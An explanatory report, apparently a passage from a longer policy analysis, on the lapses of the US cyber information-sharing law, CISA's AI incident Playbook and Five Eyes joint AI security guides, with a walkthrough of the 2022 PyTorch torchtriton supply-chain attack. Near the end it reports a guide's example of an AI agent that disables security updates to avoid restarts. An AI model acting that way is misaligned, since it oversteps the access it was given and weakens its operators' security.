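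An organization can put the technical indicators in one document and any broader account of the model's behavior in another. A lawyer can then approve the first quickly without deciding whether the Act covers the second.

### The Act's lapses and the fight over renewal

Congress originally passed the Act for ten years. The Act has lapsed twice since that period ended, and Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) gives the dates.

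| Period | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| Through September 30, 2025 | In force |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed |
| November 12, 2025, to January 30, 2026 | In force under a short extension |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed |
| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | In force under a second extension |
| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | In force under a third extension |

The latest extension of the Act came in a temporary government funding bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). If the Act expires again, companies can still share information, but its protections won't apply to new sharing. Whether a report is protected can therefore depend on when the company sends it as well as on what it contains.

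The main obstacle to a longer renewal is Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee. He wants any long-term renewal to ban federal officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has proposed a ten-year extension without changes and accuses Paul of confusing the law with the agency, which share the initials CISA. The Trump administration also supports a straightforward extension, according to Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*.

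On November 1, 2026, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal in the annual defense bill. They argued that AI can now find and exploit flaws "at machine speed", so defenders must share information faster, which requires legal certainty. Daniel prefers a medium-term renewal that would give Congress time to update the law for AI. A shorter renewal would give companies less certainty, but a ten-year renewal without changes could leave the law's gaps on AI in place until 2036.

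The House passed its defense bill, which includes the ten-year renewal, on July 22 by a vote of 216 to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The close vote is poor evidence of how much support the renewal has, because the bill covered all military spending. The year before, the House homeland security committee had unanimously approved a separate renewal through 2035. The Senate's defense bill has no such provision, and it failed a procedural vote on July 14. In late November, Bureaucracy Times still described a standoff.

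It is uncertain how much harm another lapse would do. A congressional staff member quoted by CNAS predicted that sharing would fall by "maybe" 80 to 90 percent if the law expired. But Daniel told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term extension. The Act was in force for most of that time, and his group's members were already used to sharing. He thought the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting to share, which is a particular concern for AI companies that have never worked with CISA.

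Critics doubt that the Act achieved much. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) calls the legal obstacles "a myth", noting that US antitrust authorities have long accepted legitimate sharing of technical threat information. It also reports that participation in Automated Indicator Sharing, the government's system for exchanging threat data between computers, fell by 65 percent from its 2020 peak, and that one private platform supplied 83 percent of the indicators in the federal collection in 2024.

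These figures show that one system built under the Act has serious problems, but not that companies would share just as much without legal protection. The antitrust argument also doesn't address lawsuits from customers or shareholders.

### How sharing fails

Concern about legal liability can keep organizations from reporting an incident to CISA. In November 2026, GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* found that multiple experts considered insufficient data sharing a key challenge for defenders who use AI tools. According to Bureaucracy Times, experts also told GAO that uncertainty over liability was a major reason organizations were reluctant to share. GAO was not evaluating the Playbook, but its findings suggest that the information-sharing problem CISA wanted to solve was still common almost two years after the Playbook came out.

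Inside a company, a report may wait for legal approval until the attack is over. It helps to agree in advance on who can approve a report and which technical details they can release without further review. Such arrangements are easier to make before an emergency. CyberScoop's *CISA's AI cybersecurity playbook calls for greater collaboration*, an opinion article by a former DHS and Cyber Command official, argues that the Playbook's success depends on trust.

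Reports that lack detail are another problem. If a company leaves out the model version, the prompt and the response, CISA may be unable to reproduce the attack or tell others what to look for. The Internet Governance Project reports a similar problem with automated sharing, where many recipients ignore federal threat data because it lacks the context they need to act safely. A sender can test its report by asking a colleague who did not work on the incident whether they could use it to check another system for the same attack.

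A company may send a good report and hear nothing. CISA's fact sheet sets no deadline for a reply, and silence could mean that analysts are still working, that the report was not useful or that nobody has read it. GAO's *Implementation of CISA 2015* reports that government inspectors concluded in 2023 that federal agencies were sharing threat information promptly and adequately. That review came before the Playbook and before CISA lost about a third of its staff, so it offers limited reassurance now. Senders should ask CISA to confirm receipt and should not delay their own repairs while they wait.

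### Use of the Playbook since its release

There is little public evidence of how organizations have used the Playbook. The clearest sign of its influence is that in May 2026 NIST adopted its definition of an AI cybersecurity incident as a working definition for new guidance. This shows that the Playbook has helped establish a common vocabulary, but not that companies are sending reports. JCDC may have received many reports in confidence, and CISA could publish a yearly count without naming anyone.

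No revised edition appears to be public, despite the promised updates. JCDC's condition is also unclear. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA had issued fewer alerts over the previous year, which he attributed to lower staffing and funding. He was describing the whole agency, so his comment is only indirect evidence about the staff who handle AI reports.

Other channels may take over some of this work. Trump's June 2026 order on AI security proposed a federal clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The Internet Governance Project opposes the proposal and prefers arrangements such as Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave security teams direct access to a powerful model to find flaws in their own code. Both approaches could get flaws fixed before anyone exploits them, but neither is mainly a way for victims of attacks on AI systems to warn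 others.

A separate 2022 law will require many infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents to CISA. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, which has been under White House review since October 1, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times.

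## How the US documents relate to the Five Eyes publications

The Five Eyes cyber agencies have issued a series of joint guides on building, buying and running AI systems securely. CISA promised in the Roadmap to take part in this kind of work, but the agencies must have been writing the first guide before the Roadmap came out. The joint guides mostly help an organization before an attack. The Playbook helps it afterwards, and is meant to get information about attacks to the US government.

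### What connects the documents

In objective 4.5 of the Roadmap, CISA promised to "co-develop and co-seal" advice on AI security with foreign governments and other parts of the US government, and to encourage the adoption of international best practices. The objective sets no number of guides and names no countries, so CISA could have met it with very little work.

The measure for the fourth line of effort is the share of CISA's AI guidance and policy documents developed with "U.S. interagency and international partners". It is unclear whether a document needs both kinds of partner to count. If one kind is enough, CISA could score well without working with any other country. In September 2026, for example, CISA, the NSA and the FBI issued an advisory accusing Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on a large scale. The NSA named no foreign partner when it announced the advisory,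 but it might still raise CISA's score as much as a guide issued by all five countries.

CISA also credits Australia's ACSC and the UK's NCSC as contributors to the Playbook, but not the Canadian or New Zealand agencies, which may have had no comments on the draft. A credit is a weaker endorsement than an agency's seal, because CISA issued the Playbook as a JCDC document and not as joint advice. The Playbook's resource list includes one Five Eyes guide.

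Finally, CISA can pass a Playbook report to a foreign agency if the sender's Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) label allows it:

| Label | Can CISA pass the report to a foreign agency? |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED or TLP:AMBER+STRICT | No, unless the sender agrees |
| TLP:AMBER | Doubtful, because a foreign agency is not obviously a "client" of CISA |
| TLP:GREEN | Yes, within the cybersecurity community |
| TLP:CLEAR | Yes, and CISA can also publish it |

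A company that labels a report TLP:AMBER should state whether it accepts sharing abroad. A TLP:GREEN label permits sharing but does not require it, so CISA may still decide not to pass the report on.

### The joint publications

The table lists the main joint publications on AI security from November 2023 to June 2026. "All five" means that at least one cyber agency from each Five Eyes country signed.

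| Date and title | Lead | Signatories | Subject | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* | UK's NCSC, with CISA | All five and 13 other countries | Building AI systems | Make security a core requirement from design through operation |
| January 2024, *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* | Australia's ACSC | All five, Germany, Israel, Japan, Norway, Singapore and Sweden | Using AI systems | Require multifactor authentication, limit privileged access, check the system's health and keep logs |
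| April 2024, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | NSA | All five | Running AI systems that someone else built | Deal with known flaws, and be able to detect and respond to attacks |
| May 2025, *AI Data Security* | NSA | United States, United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand | Data for training and running AI | Track where data came from and check that nobody has altered it |
| December 2025, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* | CISA and Australia's ACSC | All five, Germany and the Netherlands | AI in systems that control physical equipment | Weigh the risks first, and keep human oversight and a safe way to fail |
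| May 2026, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* | Australia's ACSC | All five | AI agents, which can plan and act with little human involvement | Use agents only for low-risk tasks, with as little access as possible |
| June 2026, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* | No single lead | Heads of six agencies from all five | Effects of advanced AI on cyber risk | Reduce exposure, patch faster, replace old systems, control access and prepare for incidents |

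The United States did not lead all of this work. CISA (2024) said the ACSC led *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, while the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center published the April 2024 guide, according to CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024). Australia also appears to have led the guide on AI agents, though the evidence is less direct. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* says that Canada "joined" the ACSC in releasing it, and Australia holds the copyright.

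"Five Eyes guidance" is also a loose name for the series. Chile, Nigeria and South Korea were among the countries that signed the 2023 guidelines, and Canada did not sign *AI Data Security*. Only the April 2024 guide and the two 2026 publications carry the names of all five countries and no others.

Some of the guides have a narrower audience than their titles suggest. NSA (2024) intended *Deploying AI Systems Securely* for defense companies and the owners of national security systems, but CISA encouraged any organization that runs an AI system built by an outside developer to apply the guide where relevant.

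### How far the Roadmap caused this work

CISA released the Roadmap on November 14, 2023. CISA (2023) announced the first joint guidelines on November 26, with the seals of 23 organizations. Twelve days is too short to write such a text and get 18 countries to approve it, so the agencies must have started earlier. CISA may have included objective 4.5 because it knew a joint guide was nearly ready.

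British sources describe other origins for the guidelines. The NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* says that the agency's head, Lindy Cameron, had warned in June 2023 against adding security to AI systems as an afterthought. In *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, NCSC official Claire W connected the guidelines to the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted on November 1 and 2. She also mentioned the G7's work on a code of conduct for AI developers, US companies' voluntary commitments, and President Biden's executive order, but not the Roadmap.

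In its press release, CISA listed the Roadmap beside the guidelines as part of a wider American effort on AI security, but did not claim that one had led to the other. The British release called the guidelines "UK-led", while CISA's director, Jen Easterly, said that CISA and the NCSC had led the work together.

The Roadmap and the guidelines both say that makers of AI systems should take ownership of their customers' security, practice "radical transparency and accountability" and make secure design a top business priority. Both documents took these from the three "secure by design" principles that CISA, the NCSC and other agencies had already published, so the similar wording is weak evidence that the Roadmap shaped the guidelines.

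Four of the seven publications in the table came out after CISA archived the Roadmap, apparently in April 2025, and CISA signed all four. Its participation therefore did not depend on having a current AI roadmap or on Biden's executive order, which had been revoked by then.

The Roadmap may still have had an effect. Its written promise may have helped CISA's staff get time and money for joint projects, or been a reason the agency helped lead the 2025 guide on operational technology. CISA's operating plans for those years might show whether it assigned people to this work because of objective 4.5. The public record supports the smaller claim that CISA kept its promise to produce joint guidance and would probably have produced some of it anyway.

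The Playbook's influence is easier to see. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six agencies, recommends "a collaborative security approach" and cites the Playbook as an example. Its further reading list includes the Playbook but not the Roadmap. This is a modest endorsement, because CISA was one of the six agencies and was recommending its own document. However, the Canadian and New Zealand agencies, which were not credited in the Playbook, joined in the recommendation.

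### One attack, before and after: the PyTorch dependency

A case about PyTorch in the Playbook's appendix shows how the two kinds of document complement each other. PyTorch is a free software library that many developers use to build AI models. It relies on smaller packages, called dependencies, which the installer downloads automatically.

PyTorch's developers kept one of these packages, torchtriton, on their own server. In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. The installer gave PyPI priority over PyTorch's server, so people who installed the test version of PyTorch on Linux between December 25 and 30 could receive the attacker's package instead of the real one.

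The malicious package sent the attacker system information and files, including SSH keys, which can give access to other computers. PyTorch's developers renamed the real package and reserved the old name on PyPI so that nobody could misuse it again.

No AI model malfunctioned in this attack, and the same trick can work against software unrelated to AI. But many of the victims were probably building AI systems, and a stolen key might have let the attacker reach their models or training data.

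The 2023 joint guidelines, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) also published, advise developers on what to do before an attack. Developers should get software components from verified suppliers, examine outside libraries before using them, and hold suppliers to the same security standards as themselves. They should also track their models, data and software, and be able to restore a known good version after an attack. The agencies also recommend software bills of materials (SBOMs), which would help a company find out whether it had installed torchtriton.

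In the 2026 guide, the agencies warn about a threat closer to the PyTorch attack, "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool under a legitimate or similar name. They recommend a list of approved tools and versions that the organization regularly checks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) had already warned, in a separate guide to the AI supply chain, that ready-made models and outside datasets can arrive compromised.

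Advice to use trusted sources would not have been enough by itself, because the victims thought they were installing PyTorch from its real developers, and most programmers also trust PyPI. A company that compared each package's digital fingerprint with that of an approved copy would have detected the fake. The 2023 guidelines recommend such fingerprints for model files and datasets, and a careful reader could apply the idea to ordinary software.

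In the 2026 guide, the agencies also recommend replacing permanent passwords and keys with temporary ones that expire when a job is finished. This could limit the damage when prevention fails, because an attacker would gain nothing from stealing an expired key.

If the Playbook had existed in 2022 and an American robotics company had found the malicious package on December 27, the Playbook would have asked the company to tell CISA the package's name and version, where it came from, when the company installed it, and which internet address received the stolen files. The company would also have reported that the attack happened during development, before any customer used the model. The form's questions about malicious prompts would not have applied.

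The company could mark these technical details TLP:GREEN so that other organizations could search their own computers, and put a stricter label on the list of keys and files it had lost.

CISA could confirm with PyTorch's developers that the problem exists, remove the company's name, and send the TLP:GREEN details to the NCSC and the ACSC, which could then warn organizations in Britain and Australia. If the company had marked everything TLP:AMBER+STRICT, CISA would first have to ask it for permission, and more people might install the package while CISA waited.

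PyTorch's developers might well warn the public faster than this chain of agencies would, so the company should contact the developers at the same time. Government channels would be more useful for details that the developers lacked or could not publish, such as signs that the same attacker was targeting several robotics companies.

It is hard to know how quickly the agencies pass warnings to each other. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), the agencies' heads call the partnership "deep and transparent" and describe sharing threat information as critical to collective security, but they give no figures on speed or volume. They also have an obvious interest in presenting the partnership well.

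### Choosing the right document

An organization in any country that plans or runs an AI system should start with the joint guidance. A company that builds a medical chatbot needs the 2023 guidelines, while a hospital that only uses the chatbot will get more from *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*. If the hospital later lets the system book appointments and send emails on its own, the 2026 guide to agents becomes relevant. A water company that wants AI to adjust its pumps should read the guide to operational technology.

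A US organization can use the Playbook to report an attack to CISA. Organizations elsewhere should normally start with their own national agency, which knows the local law and can offer local help. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, for example, takes reports by phone on 1300 CYBER1. A British company can report an attack to the NCSC, which may share the report with CISA.

Some incidents call for more than one report. If an attacker steals data from a Canadian hospital through a flaw in an American developer's model, the hospital could tell the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and the developer, and the developer could then report the flaw to CISA. The hospital could also write to CISA directly, but it should not assume that the 2015 Act, a US law, protects it from legal claims in Canada.

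### Where the advice overlaps and where it differs

The documents all treat AI security as a branch of ordinary cybersecurity. In the Roadmap, CISA wrote that "fundamental security practices still apply" to AI software. The 2026 guide advises organizations to manage AI risks within their existing security frameworks, and the agency heads acknowledged in June 2026 that their five recommended actions "are not new". The documents repeatedly recommend limiting access, keeping good logs and having a tested emergency plan.

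The guides assign responsibility for security differently. In the 2023 guidelines, the agencies argue that users often lack the knowledge to judge an AI system's risks, so the provider should be responsible for users' security. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, the advice in *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* consists of measures users can take themselves, such as multifactor authentication. A hospital has good reason to follow this advice even if it thinks the provider should have done more, because its patients will suffer if the provider has failed.

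The two 2026 publications also differ in tone. In May, the agencies advised organizations to use AI agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and to put containing risk ahead of efficiency. Seven weeks later, the agencies' heads warned that attackers were already using AI to move faster and that defenders "must do the same". A company could follow both by choosing its tools carefully, for example by letting AI flag suspicious logins for a human to review without letting an agent delete accounts on its own. But a manager who read only the June statement might adopt powerful agents faster than the May guide recommends.

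A more practical difference is how the documents treat harm without an attacker. The May guide describes an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible, which turns off security updates to avoid restarts. The agencies treat this as a security risk. Under the Playbook, however, an incident must endanger a system "without lawful authority", and it is unclear how that phrase applies to a company's own agent using access the company gave it. The company could still describe the problem to JCDC as an early warning, but it should ask a lawyer whether the 2015 Act would cover the report.

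None of these publications is binding in itself. The 2026 guide states that it is general material, not legal advice, and disclaims liability for losses that result from relying on it. A regulator or a customer can still make the advice binding. For example, a bank's contract with an AI supplier can require the supplier to follow the 2023 guidelines.
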